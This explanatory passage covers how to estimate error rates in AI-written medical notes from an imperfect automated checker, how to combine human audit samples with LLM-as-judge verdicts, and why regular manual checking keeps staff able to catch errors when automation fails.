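F = p·a + (1 − p)·b, so p = (F − b) / (a − b)

If the checker flags 4 percent of all notes and 3 percent of correct ones, the true error rate depends on the share of wrong notes it catches. The error rate is 1.3 percent if the checker catches 80 percent of them, and 2.7 percent if it catches 40 percent. To estimate that share, someone has to compare a sample of notes with the recordings. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations skip this step and either treat the AI's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. A small random sample isn't enough, because 300 notes with a 1 percent error rate contain only about three wrong ones. A hospital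 could add notes with deliberate mistakes to the test, as long as it kept them out of patients' files.

Combining human labels with AI verdicts often works better than using either alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that a small human sample gives an imprecise estimate, while many AI verdicts give a biased one, so researchers use the human labels to correct the bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether the combination is more reliable than human labels alone depends on the AI checker's accuracy and the true error rate.

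An inaccurate AI judge adds very little to a set of human labels. *The RAT* (2026) reports that adding 5,000 AI judgments to 200 human ones reduced the width of the uncertainty range only from 0.094 to 0.080. Uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so about 76 more human labels would have had the same effect. The AI judge was an old, small model that often approved bad answers. A current model might help more, but an organisation would need human labels to find out.

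The argument for having people check a sample is stronger. They don't have to check most of the output, and the sample needn't grow with the volume, so checking takes less work per result as AI produces more. Two people could label each sampled case separately and discuss any disagreements, which would make the labels more reliable. They should work from the underlying data without seeing the automated verdict.

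Regular manual checks also keep people in practice for when the automated checker fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much to spend on its staff's checking skills. The organisation detects 99.3 percent of errors with the best automated checker in the model and 86.8 percent with the weakest. But with the best checker, it stops paying for routine practice, and its staff detect only 21.5 percent of errors when the checker first breaks down, compared with 75 percent when the weakest checker does.

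Those numbers come from a model, but medicine offers some evidence of the effect. Gan and Gan cite a 2025 study of doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Afterward, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could also explain the fall.

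The law already requires regular practice in some industries. Licensed operators of US nuclear reactors must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their licenses active, and airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. A hospital could similarly have each doctor check a few randomly chosen notes against the recordings every quarter, and use the results as its audit sample.
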